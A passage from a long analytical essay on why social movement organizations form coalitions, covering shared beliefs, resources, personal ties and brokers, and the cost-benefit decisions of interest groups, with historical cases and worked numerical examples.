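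One objection is that the suffragists may have changed their argument because they wanted allies. If so, ideological distance is partly a choice, and a group that needs a partner badly enough can find arguments the partner will accept. McCammon (2000), in *Stirring Up Suffrage Sentiment*, a study of how state suffrage organizations formed between 1866 and 1914, found that how suffragists framed their case also mattered for building their own organizations, as did resources. A defender of the ideological view can reply that the suffragists still had to change their argument before the coalitions formed. Both views may be right, since groups can often change what they say in public more easily than what they care about most.

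Suffragists also could not choose partners by belief alone, because most women could not vote and the movement needed allies who could. Good Authority describes how the National American Woman Suffrage Association had to learn to work with farmers' organizations, labor unions and minor parties, starting with its first state victory in Colorado in 1893.

Closer agreement with the WCTU also created a problem for suffragists. Brewers and distillers fought suffrage hard because they feared that women would vote for prohibition. The Library of Congress notes that the suffrage leaders Carrie Chapman Catt and Abigail Scott Duniway at one point considered the WCTU harmful to their cause for this reason. Although the two movements could now agree on why women should vote, they still had good reason to keep some distance in public.

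### When a new issue becomes central

A group can lose coalition partners without changing its beliefs. Feminists for Life, an American organization that opposes abortion, once campaigned with NOW and other feminist groups against sexual and domestic violence and for the Equal Rights Amendment, which would have written equality of the sexes into the Constitution. Van Dyke and Amos cite research by Kelsy Kretschmer (2014), who found that feminist organizations did not often discuss abortion in the early 1970s. In 1973 the Supreme Court recognized a constitutional right to abortion in *Roe v. Wade*, and the issue became prominent for feminists. Support for abortion rights came to determine who counted as a feminist, and Feminists for Life had increasing difficulty finding partners.

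Suppose two groups agree about domestic violence and equal pay but disagree completely about abortion. If abortion grows from a tenth of their members' concerns to half, the groups go from disagreeing on a tenth of those concerns to disagreeing on half, even though neither has changed its position.

Abortion-rights groups also had a strategic reason to avoid working with Feminists for Life. Ziegler observes in *Women's Rights on the Right* that pro-life feminism helps present opponents of abortion as pro-woman. A feminist organization that shared a platform with Feminists for Life, even on another subject, could have made that claim more believable.

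In 2005, Christianity Today's *Where Does Feminists for Life Fit in the Pro-life Community?* quoted a conservative legal scholar who said that, despite the break, the group still worked with other feminists on violence against women and child support. Groups can apparently keep cooperating on a narrow issue despite a dispute over who belongs to the movement.

### Different reasons for the same law

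The main counterexample to the ideological view is the American campaign for clean food in the late 19th century, which Jeffrey Haydu (2012) studied. Van Dyke and Amos describe how three organizations took a range of political actions together even though each objected to adulterated food for a different reason. The Farmers' Alliance in the West saw a threat from big business in the East. The WCTU argued that impure food led to diseased appetites and drinking. The National Consumers' League called on women to act because they were responsible for protecting the household.

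Haydu argues that the partners' different interpretations helped make a broader coalition possible, and were not just differences they put up with. Each organization could appeal to its own supporters in terms they already accepted, and a farmer angry at Eastern companies did not need an opinion on temperance. A single agreed message might have appealed to fewer people.

Van Dyke and Amos reply that the amount of agreement groups need depends on how closely they work together. Less agreement may be enough for a casual or temporary alliance. Partners who attend meetings and plan events together need more closely matched beliefs and habits, as the disputes in the Dutch antiwar coalition suggest. Local campaigns for community change may also need more agreement because their members interact so often.

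This reply is plausible, but it would be more convincing if researchers had measured how closely groups worked together before they knew whether the groups had succeeded. Otherwise, they can call any alliance that survives disagreement a loose one. A better test would follow the same organizations through a loose alliance and a close one, to see whether a disagreement that was harmless in the first caused trouble in the second.

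The clean food partners' separate diagnoses also led to compatible measures, an advantage that other groups may lack. A law against adulterated food could serve farmers, temperance campaigners and housewives alike. Cooperation is harder when groups' diagnoses call for different laws.

### Opponents who share a goal

Whittier separates what movements believe from how they treat each other, and combines the two in a table of nine relationships.

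| | Congruent beliefs and identity | Neutral | Opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperation toward a shared goal** | Coalition | Pragmatic coalition | Collaborative adversaries |
| **No direct contact** | Spillover | Disengaged | Détente |
| **Opposition** | Niche competitors | Pragmatic opponents | Opposing movements |

"Congruent" here means broadly compatible. Labor and environmental activists qualify because both are progressive. Neutral movements have beliefs that neither match nor conflict. They may cooperate for practical reasons, ignore each other, or clash over strategy or because of their allies. Movements in détente have opposed beliefs but leave each other alone. These are ideal types, and real relationships can fall between them.

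The table shows that agreement and cooperation do not always occur together. Niche competitors agree but work against each other, while collaborative adversaries cooperate on one goal even though they oppose each other's wider aims.

Whittier's example of collaborative adversaries is the relationship between American feminists and conservatives who campaigned against pornography in the 1980s. Scholars have widely cited it as the only coalition that formed despite opposed ideologies. If they are right, ideological distance does not set a firm limit on coalitions.

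Both movements wanted to eliminate pornography. The feminists held that it degraded women and promoted violence against them, while the conservatives objected that it endangered the family by encouraging lust and sex outside marriage. They used similar tactics but never protested together. Feminists led tours of red-light districts, conservatives picketed 7-Eleven stores that sold pornographic magazines, and neither movement's press covered the other's tours or pickets.

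Feminist and conservative opponents of pornography came closest to working together over a city ordinance. In 1983 the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon and the writer Andrea Dworkin drafted a law that defined pornography as a violation of women's civil rights and allowed women to sue over it. Conservatives hoped this approach would avoid the constitutional limits on obscenity law. In Minneapolis, feminists turned out to support the ordinance, and the one conservative activist who spoke for it before the city council later retracted his statement. In Indianapolis a few months later, conservative organizations brought members to a crucial vote and local feminist groups stayed away. Both councils passed the ordinance, but the mayor of Minneapolis vetoed it and the courts struck down the Indianapolis version.

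The limited direct cooperation took place largely out of sight. MacKinnon, the only feminist involved in Indianapolis, worked with the ordinance's sponsor, Beulah Coughenour, an antifeminist Republican councilwoman. MacKinnon apparently helped with the wording, helped organize witnesses and testified before the council, but did not lobby individual members, some of whom assumed she was a conservative.

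Even this much contact put reputations at risk. Coughenour told a journalist that working with radical feminists was "very dangerous". Other feminists criticized MacKinnon, who repeatedly defended the collaboration and played down Coughenour's conservatism. Many feminists already opposed the antipornography campaign because they feared for free expression or sexual freedom, and the apparent alliance with the right gave them another reason to oppose it. The conservatives risked less because hardly anyone in their wider movement opposed the campaign.

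The feminist and conservative movements mostly kept apart in national politics. Congress held 27 hearings on pornography between 1981 and 1991, and 13 activists from each movement testified, but only one hearing included both. Twelve of the conservatives represented organizations, compared with four of the feminists. This gave the conservatives more influence because a witness who represents an organization seems to have constituents. Some conservatives borrowed feminist language about harm to women, mostly between 1984 and 1988, but the feminists did not borrow conservative arguments. The conservatives who used feminist language still asked for tougher obscenity laws, which the feminists opposed.

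Whittier argues that this was not a coalition, because the movements lacked most of what coalition partners share. They had no earlier ties, no overlapping networks and no agreed way of presenting the issue. They held no joint protests and set up no rules or structure for working together. Two people cooperated in one city, but their movements' organizations did not. If Whittier is right, the best-known exception to the ideological limit does not count as one.

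Whittier's table risks settling the question by definition, since it does not count cooperation between opposed movements as a coalition, however close the cooperation becomes. But coalitions pool money or effort under almost any definition, and these organizations did not. Whittier also examined the papers of Women Against Violence in Pornography and Media, one of the two major feminist groups, and found no correspondence with conservative antipornography organizations. Secret contacts may have gone unrecorded, but it would be hard for organizations to run a coalition without leaving a written trace.

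Whittier lists many other issues on which opposed movements have shared a goal, including human trafficking, prison reform and civil liberties, and some on the left and right have since taken common positions on AI. Such relationships need an issue, such as religious freedom, that each side can interpret in its own way. Whittier considers them inherently unstable and expects them to become coalitions only if the participants change their beliefs, break with their own movements, or both. The results tend to favor the stronger side. After the courts rejected the Indianapolis ordinance, conservatives returned to obscenity and zoning laws, and the Justice Department stepped up obscenity enforcement. By the late 1980s the antipornography feminists had lost ground and were isolated from both the conservatives and the rest of the women's movement.

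## Whether scarce or plentiful resources favor cooperation

Groups with compatible beliefs still have to decide whether they have the resources to work together. Some argue that scarcity encourages cooperation, because groups that are short of something can share costs or borrow from a partner. Others argue that scarcity makes groups focus on their own survival and compete for the remaining donors, so only groups with plenty can spare staff for joint work.

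More of the published research links coalitions to plentiful resources than to scarce ones. Van Dyke and Amos cite ten works for the claim that plentiful resources make coalitions more likely, and three for the claim that groups join coalitions to gain something they lack. They cite Suzanne Staggenborg's study of the American abortion-rights movement for both claims, so the two can't be complete opposites. In McCammon and Van Dyke's comparison of case studies, plentiful resources often mattered in combination with compatible beliefs.

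The claims that scarce resources favor cooperation and that plentiful ones do may concern different resources. According to the University of Wisconsin's *Organizations, External Resources, and Professionalization*, an annotated reading list, the sociologists Bob Edwards, John McCarthy and Dane Mataic distinguish material, human, social-organizational, cultural and moral resources. A group can have plenty of one resource and lack another, such as when it has money but no lawyers, or skilled volunteers who have no free evenings.

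### When money runs short

Zald and McCarthy expect more competition and open conflict among organizations with similar goals when the amount of money sympathizers can spare shrinks. That amount depends on the state of the economy, the number of sympathizers and how well organizations reach them.

The NAACP's quarrel with its former Legal Defense Fund became more strident in the late 1970s, when money for civil rights organizations was declining. Donors had already been confusing the organizations for two decades, so the decline in funding plausibly explains the timing.

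By contrast, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) expanded in the early 1970s with little open conflict. It moved from free-speech lawsuits into women's rights, abortion rights and opposition to the Vietnam War, and gained tens of thousands of members by mail. This put it in competition for support with NOW, the abortion-rights group NARAL and many antiwar organizations, but Zald and McCarthy point out that donors had more to give in those years.

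Money from institutions seems to work differently from individual donations. In New York City's tenants' movement, more institutional funding led to a greater variety of organizations and more competition for the money. A person who gives to one group often hears from similar groups and may support them too, but a foundation with a single grant to award must turn the other applicants away. Those applicants may then attack the legitimacy of the group that won.

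The effect of a grant on cooperation depends partly on how the funder awards it. Zald and McCarthy expect conflict when several organizations submit proposals and the funder picks one, and cooperation when the funder offers grants to coalitions. The Ford Foundation, for instance, funded the Southwest Council of La Raza to help Mexican American organizations in several states act together.

Zald and McCarthy also expect alliances when organizations sense victory. Money is then easy to raise and survival isn't in doubt, so leaders can put the shared goal first. In a declining movement, organizations often discuss merging, which may be the only way to remain viable. Severe scarcity may therefore unite groups into a single organization rather than a coalition.

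Zald and McCarthy illustrate these hypotheses but do not test them. Van Dyke's campus study provides some support. In it, plentiful resources were associated with more coalitions within movements but not between them.

### Donations in the abortion conflict

Staggenborg (1986), in *Coalition Work in the Pro-Choice Movement*, explains how a political event can ease competition for money. A threat or a chance of victory makes supporters of abortion-rights organizations more willing to donate, so the organizations compete less for each gift. It also gives them an urgent task, which is a reason to combine their efforts. Van Dyke and Amos report that the groups worked together against threatened cuts to Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, and also when states relaxed their abortion laws.

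If this explanation is right, rivalry should return once the urgency passes, because supporters give less and each organization has to look after its own budget. Maney's observation that coalitions tend to decline after an exceptional threat or opportunity is consistent with this. But a coalition could also decline because its task is finished, so a researcher would need to show that donations fell first.

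Van Dyke and Amos cite Staggenborg's study for three claims: groups cooperate to get resources they lack, groups with limited funds have little to spare for coalitions, and coalitions are more likely when resources are plentiful. All three can be true if an organization always needs some help but can take part in a coalition only when its income is high enough.

Leaders on both sides of the abortion conflict have acted as if threats attract support. When the Supreme Court declined to overturn *Roe v. Wade* in 1992 but allowed important restrictions on abortion, both sides eagerly declared themselves the losers, according to Staggenborg's *Movement and Countermovement Mobilization in the US Abortion Conflict* (2024). Victory can make support harder to find. After *Roe*, abortion-rights groups had more trouble mobilizing people, although their opponents' attacks kept giving them reasons to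 organize.

The link between threats and donations may be weaker in other movements. According to the University of Wisconsin list, McCarthy's research from the early 1980s found that abortion-rights organizations depended on donations from scattered supporters. Their opponents had relatively little money and relied on volunteers and churches. In a movement like the opponents', a threat might increase volunteering more than donations.

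More money does not remove every obstacle to cooperation either. Staggenborg observed in 1986 that when groups shared few members, their ideological differences grew worse and led to misunderstandings that better communication might have prevented.

### What a partner can supply

Before *Roe*, NARAL looked for partners because it needed particular kinds of help. Its allies included women's liberation, religious and medical groups. In *Mechanisms of Coalition Formation*, Halfmann (2023) argues that when an organization sees an opportunity in a new political venue, such as the courts instead of a legislature, it lacks the specific resources it needs there and seeks them from another organization. In Staggenborg's explanation, an opportunity increases the supply of money, whereas in Halfmann's it exposes a shortage of other resources.

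Civil rights organizations also divided up their work. In 1961 the Congress of Racial Equality (CORE) began the Freedom Rides, in which Black and white passengers traveled through the South together to challenge segregation on interstate buses. The NAACP strained its resources to provide lawyers for arrested CORE members. Zald and McCarthy expect such agreements to be easier between organizations whose specialties differ without conflicting. Two groups that specialized in bus protests would have had less to offer each other.

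The sociologist Angie Chung studied a coalition of Korean immigrants and African Americans in Los Angeles that formed over the use of public space. This coalition also depended on an exchange, in which the Korean immigrants mainly contributed money and the African Americans contributed experience and contacts. When both partners are short of money, they can save by sharing costs, but neither can make up the other's shortage.

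If one partner has far more resources than the other, the exchange may be lopsided. Van Dyke and Amos report Clifford Bob's suggestion that disadvantaged peoples increasingly seek help from international organizations because they feel they lack the resources or influence to win alone. The Ogoni won such help partly because their leader, Ken Saro-Wiwa, was skilled at handling the media and crafting a message, but they also played down their demand for autonomy.

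The international organizations may not have needed to demand this change. They could choose among many groups that wanted help, while the Ogoni had few possible patrons, which gave them a strong reason to adapt their appeal in advance. In other coalitions the pressure is more direct. Van Dyke and Amos note that conflict can arise when rich partners try to take control, or when other members suspect them of trying. Bob's research shows that international partners can help a group succeed, so a poor group may reasonably accept unequal terms.

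### Cooperating without losing donors

Groups that share donors do not always guard them closely. Friends of the Earth began when a faction of the Sierra Club's leadership lost several debates over tactics and left. The Sierra Club still lent the new organization its mailing list, and the two later ran joint activities.

Shared supporters can encourage cooperation. In the 1970s, about 30 percent of the members of Common Cause, an American citizens' lobby, also belonged to the League of Women Voters. Many organizations that recruited by mail kept fewer than half of their members from one year to the next. Zald and McCarthy therefore expected leaders to show that they cooperated while keeping their organizations' images distinct.

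Will Hathaway and David Meyer studied how American peace groups managed this in the 1980s while lobbying Congress during the campaign for a nuclear weapons freeze. The groups presented a united front to politicians but stressed their differences to their own supporters, a practice Hathaway and Meyer called "cooperative differentiation". This can work because a member of Congress mainly wants to know how much support a bill has, whereas a donor wants to know why this particular group deserves money. It doesn't remove all the drawbacks of working together, though. Van Dyke and Amos cite the same study as evidence that coalitions can drain their members' resources and increase competition.

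The ACLU's later experience suggests that an organization with an unclear profile can lose many members. When the ACLU defended the right of Nazis to march in Skokie, Illinois, its membership renewals fell drastically. Many of its newer members had joined because of its other campaigns and did not support the decision. A coalition partner's actions could similarly drive donors away.

This example, with invented figures, shows how this risk affects the choice between joint and separate campaigns. Suppose two equal groups can campaign separately for $60,000 each, or split the $80,000 cost of a joint campaign, which includes $20,000 of staff time for coordination. Working together saves them $40,000 in total, but they lose some donations because donors find it harder to tell them apart. Financially, the joint campaign is better if they lose less than $40,000 in total donations. The table shows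 how much each group has left after paying for the campaign.

| Total donations to both groups | Separate campaigns | Joint, 2% of donations lost | Joint, 8% lost | Joint, 15% lost | Share lost at which the choice flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $40,000 | $58,000 | $52,000 | $45,000 | 20% |
| $400,000 | $140,000 | $156,000 | $144,000 | $130,000 | 10% |
| $800,000 | $340,000 | $352,000 | $328,000 | $300,000 | 5% |

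If the groups always lose 8 percent of their donations by campaigning together, a joint campaign leaves them better off when donations total $200,000 or $400,000, but not when they total $800,000. The saving stays the same while the loss grows with donations, so scarcity favors cooperation.

Plentiful resources can favor cooperation if competition eases as donations rise. Suppose that in a quiet year donations total $400,000 and a joint campaign would cost the groups 15 percent of that, or $60,000, so they campaign separately. A threat then doubles donations to $800,000 and makes donors less particular about which group they support. The loss from a joint campaign falls to 2 percent, or $16,000, and the groups now do better together. If the loss had fallen only to 8 percent, or $64,000, they would have stayed apart despite having twice as much money. Staggenborg's explanation therefore works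 here only if competition eases a great deal.

Very poor groups may be unable to cooperate even when cooperating would leave them with more money. With total donations of $130,000, each group has $5,000 left after a separate campaign, compared with almost $20,000 after a joint one that loses 8 percent of donations. But if each has to provide its $10,000 of staff time for coordination before it can cut back its own campaign, neither can afford to start.

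These figures leave out the chance of winning, which could justify a joint campaign that loses money.

### Money, skills and time

Groups have the clearest reason to cooperate when they lack skills that a potential partner has. A shortage of time discourages cooperation, because partners have to meet before they can save time by dividing the work.

ORS Impact's *Factors that Support Coalition Formation* (2025), a review of research for an American foundation, reports that people who worked long hours or held several jobs could not join coalitions. Rural areas had fewer people to fill staff positions, so coalitions there relied more on volunteers. The review also found that advocates from medium and large organizations were more likely to join coalitions. Outside support can ease a staff shortage, as in a Wisconsin network of labor and environmental groups where unions provided the support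 staff.

*Coalition work among environmental groups*, a survey of the groups' leaders, found more coalition work where professional leaders had ties to other movement organizations. Professional leaders may have more time for meetings, but the survey does not separate the effect of time from that of their ties.

The effect of money is harder to determine. A general shortage probably drives apart groups that rely on the same donors and have similar skills, but the chance to share costs encourages them to cooperate. A larger budget can pay for skills and staff time, so a group that has one may need a partner's lawyers less but find it easier to send someone to meetings. A study that measures only budgets can't separate these effects.

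A better study would record each organization's income, skills and available staff hours every year, starting before it joined a coalition. Donor records could show whether people who begin giving to one group give less to another, and whether this changes when a threat appears. ORS Impact describes coalitions as a way to reduce competition, whereas in Staggenborg's explanation competition eases first and cooperation follows. Monthly figures for donations and joint actions could help show which happens first, or whether each encourages the other.

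Experiments could measure how much support a group loses when the public has more trouble distinguishing it from its partners. *Coalitions as frames*, a conference paper from August 2026, uses online survey experiments to examine how public mention of a coalition affects bystanders' support for an environmental organization. Similar experiments could test whether donors give less after a group announces a partnership, and whether clearly explaining each partner's role prevents the loss.

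A foundation with more suitable applicants than it can fund could provide more direct evidence if it assigned grants of equal value by lottery. Some groups would receive unrestricted money, others a specialist such as a lawyer, and others paid staff time to use as they wished. Differences in how many groups later joined coalitions would show which shortage had mattered most.

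## The case that personal ties and brokers decide who joins

Two organizations may never find out that each has what the other lacks, because nobody in one knows anybody in the other. Some scholars think personal ties largely explain why coalitions include some groups and leave out others. In the strongest version of this view, many groups face the same threat, hold compatible beliefs and have time to spare, but they combine only if their people already know each other. Van Dyke and Amos come close to this position when they write that the importance of bridge builders to coalition formation "cannot be overstated".

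This view makes more specific predictions than its competitors. More than 2,000 organizations formally joined at least one national antiwar coalition in the United States between 2001 and 2012. Their shared opposition to war doesn't explain why a group joined one coalition and not another. If personal ties decide who joins, someone who knew the founders' contacts could predict much of a coalition's membership before its first meeting.

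### What a broker does

*Bridges, brokers and boundary spanners in collaborative networks*, a systematic review with a particular focus on health care, describes the gaps that brokers help people cross. Groups may be far apart geographically, belong to different professions or cultures, or have no basis for trusting each other.

When groups are far apart, a broker mainly carries information. Van Dyke and Amos describe how the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, put striking factory workers in Mexico in touch with sympathetic college students in the United States. The students put their universities' contracts with Nike at risk, and Nike pressed the Mexican factory to improve working conditions. Northern Irish civil rights campaigners in the 1960s had poorer communication with their American supporters, who sometimes learned of protests there only from the newspaper.

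A broker can also vouch for strangers. A group about to share its name with another wants to know whether its partner will keep its promises, and someone who has worked with both groups can answer that. The broker's advice is more believable because bad advice would damage the broker's reputation. Van Dyke and Amos quote Gretchen Arnold's observation that social ties help coalition members anticipate each other's preferences and behavior.

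Groups from different movements often also need someone to explain each side's concerns to the other. A union official may hear a demand to clean up a factory as a demand to cut jobs. A broker who knows both sides can present the campaign to the union as protection for the workers, who breathe the fumes first. The broker can also explain to the environmentalists that the union won't sign anything without a guarantee about jobs.

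Finally, brokers settle quarrels between partners. Van Dyke and Amos cite Silke Roth's research on labor and women's organizations as evidence that bridging organizations help coalitions survive by defusing such conflict. If both sides trust the broker, each can take complaints to it privately before the dispute reaches a meeting or the press.

### Who joined Win Without War

The best-known evidence for the role of ties concerns Win Without War, which formed in late 2002 to oppose an American invasion of Iraq. According to The Nation's *Mainstreaming the Antiwar Movement?*, separate efforts in Washington and Hollywood converged that November. The NAACP, the National Council of Churches, the National Organization for Women, about 100 entertainers and others launched the coalition in December. InfluenceWatch's *Win Without War* lists other founding members, including organizations of Catholic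 nuns, physicians and business leaders.

Catherine Corrigall-Brown and David Meyer studied the coalition's origins in *The Prehistory of a Coalition*, a chapter of *Strategic alliances* (Van Dyke and McCammon, 2010). Van Dyke and Amos report that past collaborations between organizations, and the social connections of five key activists, explained which organizations joined.

The career of David Cortright, one of the coalition's founders, shows how activists acquire such connections. Waging Nonviolence notes that in the 1980s he was executive director of SANE, which campaigned against nuclear weapons. MERIP, which publishes research on the Middle East, described him as a veteran of the nuclear freeze campaign and a key figure behind both Win Without War and United for Peace and Justice. Someone who has spent two decades in peace campaigns can phone the leaders of many organizations directly.

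Reputation may also explain who joined. The organizers called Win Without War the "new mainstream coalition to oppose Bush war policy", so they presumably wanted well-known and respectable members. Experienced activists are likely to know the leaders of such organizations anyway. A researcher could separate the two explanations by looking for mainstream organizations that opposed the war but had no contact with the founders. If few of them joined, while most of those with contacts did, ties mattered apart from reputation.

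It can also be hard to identify key activists fairly after a coalition has formed. Researchers may consider an activist important because many of that person's contacts joined, but then it would be circular to use the activist's importance to explain why they joined. A list of key activists drawn up at the start of the organizing would avoid this problem.

### Bridges between movements

Ties ought to matter most between movements whose members rarely meet. Fred Rose (2000) studied environmental, labor and peace organizations, which struggled to collaborate because of class differences. Van Dyke and Amos report that bridge builders were critical to overcoming these divisions. Union members and middle-class activists may differ in how they run a meeting or how bluntly they argue, and someone familiar with both groups can keep each from taking offense.

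Brian Obach's 2004 research on labor and environmental groups also supports the view that brokers influence whether coalitions form and who joins them. These groups deal with different officials, so they rarely meet in their ordinary work, and a broker can bring them together. But similar brokers may have tried and failed elsewhere.

Surveys can include organizations that stay out of coalitions. In *Coalition work among environmental groups*, Shaffer asked the groups' leaders about centralization, leadership, members' activity and advocacy tactics. Groups did more coalition work when they had well-connected professional leaders, when their members were highly active, and when they used inside tactics, such as lobbying officials. The last two results may partly reflect ties too, since lobbyists from different groups meet at the same hearings and active members may belong to several groups.

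An entire organization can act as a broker. Heaney and Rojas (2014) studied antiwar groups with more than one identity, which they call hybrid organizations. A women's peace organization, for example, can approach feminist groups as a feminist group and peace groups as a peace group. Members of hybrids have experience in several movements, which may be why multi-issue groups helped build coalitions in Van Dyke's campus study. A hybrid may also make a coalition less dependent on one person, since it can keep its contacts when a member leaves.

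Activists from different groups need places to meet and form new ties. The World Social Forum, a gathering of progressive groups from around the world, has been credited with generating the worldwide protests against the Iraq War in February 2003. On the far right, music festivals, Bible studies and internet chatrooms have linked racist skinheads, neo-Nazis and members of the Ku Klux Klan. Organizers who lack ties to a possible partner can therefore build them, but they may not have time to do so when a threat arises suddenly.

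### The Berlin day care strike

If ties decide who joins, groups without them should stay apart even when they share interests. The main example is a strike by day care workers in West Berlin in the winter of 1989–90, which Ferree and Roth (1998) examined in *Gender, class and the interaction between social movements*. The strike received little support from the labor movement or from feminists, who might have been expected to support it because most day care workers are women and many mothers depend on day care to hold a job. It eventually failed.

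The feminist organizations had no one to make the strikers' case to them. They were also focused on other issues and, according to Van Dyke and Amos, did not see the day care workers' situation as worth taking up. On this account, the lack of ties affected which issues feminists saw as their own, as well as whom they could call.

The labor movement's lack of support is harder to explain by a lack of personal ties. The strikers presumably had more contact with other unions than with feminist groups, yet those contacts brought them little help. Ferree and Roth offer a broader explanation, which contrasts exclusive solidarity with inclusive solidarity that reaches across lines such as class and gender. They suggest that the strike failed because appeals to inclusive solidarity had weak structural and organizational support. A few friendships between strikers and feminists might not have changed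 that.

The strike also took place just after the Berlin Wall opened in November 1989, when the city's activists had many other concerns. Comparing it with a similar strike in a city where feminists and day care workers knew each other would show more clearly how much the missing ties mattered.

### How researchers measure brokerage

To measure brokerage, researchers draw a network in which each point is an organization and each line is a tie, such as a shared board member or a past joint campaign. In AI, overlapping signatures on public statements could serve as ties. The most common measure that takes the whole network into account is betweenness centrality, which captures how often an organization lies on the shortest route between two others. *Multi-Type Node Detection in Network Communities* gives the formula, which the network scholar Linton Freeman devised. For each pair of other organizations,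 the researcher calculates:

number of shortest paths that pass through the organization ÷ number of all shortest paths between the pair

The organization's betweenness is the sum of these fractions. Suppose A, B and C are environmental groups and D, E and F are unions. The organizations in each cluster all know one another, and C also knows D and E.

```
A       D
|\     /|\
| \   / | \
|  \ /  |  \
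|   C   |   F
|  / \  |  /
| /   \ | /
|/     \|/
B       E
```

A and B can reach the three unions only through C. C therefore lies on every shortest path between six pairs (A–D, A–E, A–F, B–D, B–E and B–F), which gives it a betweenness of 6. D scores 1.5. The pairs A–F, B–F and C–F each have two equally short routes, one through D and one through E, so D gets half a point for each pair. E also scores 1.5, for the same reason. A, B and F score 0 because they lie on no shortest path between any two others.

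| Organization | Direct ties | Betweenness | Environmental group–union pairs still connected if it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 6 of 6 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 6 of 6 |
| C | 4 | 6 | 0 of 6 |
| D | 3 | 1.5 | 6 of 6 |
| E | 3 | 1.5 | 6 of 6 |
| F | 2 | 0 | 6 of 6 |

C has only one more tie than D, but its closure would have a far greater effect. If D closes, the environmental groups can still reach E through C, and F through C and E. If C closes, A and B lose all contact with the unions, even though the remaining organizations have the same beliefs and budgets as before.

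One extra tie would make the network much less fragile. If B knew F, the clusters would stay connected without C. C's betweenness would also fall from 6 to 3, because A and B would have other short routes to the unions.

C may therefore have mixed feelings about introducing B to F. The sociologist Ronald Burt argues that brokers get more varied information, get it earlier and control where it goes. *A Weighted and Normalized Gould–Fernandez brokerage measure* summarizes this argument and Stovel and Shaw's observation that brokerage can maintain the boundaries between groups as well as integrate them. A broker who wants to stay indispensable might prefer to pass messages back and forth, even when getting the others to talk directly would better serve the shared cause.

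Real networks can depend heavily on a few people. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) examined co-authorship between researchers in AI safety and AI ethics. The best-connected 1 percent of authors lay on 58 percent of the shortest paths between the two fields. When the study removed 100 of the best-connected authors from the network, the paths through the top 1 percent disappeared, and connectivity between the fields fell much faster than in randomized versions of the network. The finding concerns co-authorship, a channel through which cooperation might develop, rather than cooperation between campaign groups.

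Betweenness is also a limited measure of who can bring groups together. In its basic form it counts every tie equally, so a 20-year friendship has the same weight as one joint letter. It also doesn't measure whether C's leader is good at settling quarrels or whether the unions trust C. A high score means an organization is in a position to act as a broker, but researchers need interviews or documents to find out whether it did.

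### Whether ties come first

Personal ties and coalitions may both result from shared beliefs, in which case the ties would have no effect of their own. People tend to befriend those who share their views, so two organizations whose leaders know each other probably agreed on a good deal to begin with.

Earlier coalitions can also produce ties. Van Dyke and Amos cite a study of a coalition focused on the European Union, in which continued collaboration strengthened ties between individuals and between organizations. The stronger ties then helped the coalition continue. But *Coalition dissolution, mobilization, and network dynamics in the U.S. antiwar movement*, which examines the split between United for Peace and Justice and ANSWER, found that the end of a coalition weakened ties between its former partners.

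This complicates the findings on Win Without War, where past collaboration partly explained who joined. Organizations that worked together in the 1980s may have done so because their aims were compatible, and those aims could have brought them together again in 2002 even if everyone who knew each other had retired.

Shared beliefs cannot account for all ties, though. *Joining the dots*, a study of brokers in Australian nutrition policy, notes that brokers can connect groups that hold different beliefs and conflict over policy. The bridge builders in Rose's research also connected people from different classes and movements, and similarity alone was unlikely to make these people friends.

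Katja Guenther's research on women's groups in two East German towns provides some evidence that ties can come before the search for coalition partners. Feminists in one town already had contacts with feminists in a Swedish city when a women's group in the town looked for partners in Sweden after German reunification. Activists in the other town had no such ties and turned to West Germany. Reunification affected both towns, so it can't explain why they chose different partners. But the feminists in the first town may have made their Swedish contacts because they admired Swedish feminism. Activists in the second town also looked for partners despite having no Swedish ties. The comparison is therefore better evidence that ties influence whom a group approaches than that a group without ties stays alone. Van Dyke and Amos also accept that groups sometimes form alliances with groups they have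 no connection to.

Researchers could get stronger evidence by following many pairs of organizations from before they first worked together. Each year, they would record what the organizations believed, whether their leaders knew each other and whether the organizations had worked together. Suppose 200 pairs have equally similar beliefs, and the leaders know each other in half of them. If 20 of the acquainted pairs form a coalition within five years and 5 of the others do, similarity of belief can't explain the difference. If about 12 pairs in each half form one, acquaintance probably makes little difference once beliefs are taken into account.

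The same records would show whether joint action leads to new ties. Ties and coalitions could well cause each other, in which case a chance meeting could have lasting effects. Two groups that happened to share an office building might run one small campaign together, get to know each other better and work together for years, while an equally compatible group across town never joined them.

Even acquainted pairs with similar stated beliefs may differ from other pairs in ways that nobody recorded, such as their leaders' temperament. Researchers could partly address this problem by studying what happens when a broker leaves for an unrelated reason, such as illness or a spouse's new job. If joint action then fell among the groups that broker had connected, but not among similar groups whose broker stayed, that would be good evidence that the broker had been helping them cooperate. Departures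 that follow a quarrel would be less useful, because the quarrel might have ended the cooperation anyway.

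## How lobbying groups decide whether to join a coalition

A broker can introduce two organizations, but each still has to decide whether working together is worthwhile. Political scientists have studied this decision mainly among interest groups, organizations that try to influence government policy, such as trade associations, unions, charities and citizens' groups. Dwidar (2025), in *Power to the Partners*, describes two older schools of thought. One held that coalitions would be rare because groups need autonomy to survive. The other held that groups benefit from coalitions because a lone group has trouble getting attention in a crowded field. Political scientists now usually combine the two views and argue that a group joins when it expects the gain in influence to outweigh the loss of independence.

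### The calculation

In its simplest form, a group should join if:

(chance of winning if it joins − chance of winning if it stays out) × value of winning + benefits only members get > cost of cooperating + loss of independence

Joining a coalition can raise a group's chance of winning because partners pool staff and contacts, and because politicians take a joint position as a sign of wide support. *When Diversity Works* (Junk 2019) calls this effect on politicians a signaling benefit. The value of winning is whatever the policy is worth to the group and its supporters. Only members get certain other benefits, such as early news of amendments and introductions to officials. Cooperating mostly takes staff time. It also reduces a group's independence, which can mean making concessions and losing donations.

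Suppose a patients' group values a new drug benefit at $1 million. The bill has a 30 percent chance of passing if the group stays out of the coalition and a 36 percent chance if it joins, so joining is worth $60,000. If cooperation costs $25,000 in staff time and the group expects to lose $20,000 in donations, it should join. If the coalition has already recruited larger patients' groups, however, one more member might raise the chance only from 36 to 37 percent. Joining would then be worth $10,000 and still cost $45,000, so the group should stay out unless membership brings it at least $35,000 in benefits that outsiders don't get.

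The free-rider problem continues after a group joins a coalition, since a member can lend its name and leave the work to others. Hojnacki (1998), in *Organized interests' advocacy behavior in alliances*, studied coalitions on five issues and found less free-riding where members coordinated their lobbying and interacted often. A group earns a good reputation for doing its share only if its allies can see what it does.

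### When groups join and when they work alone

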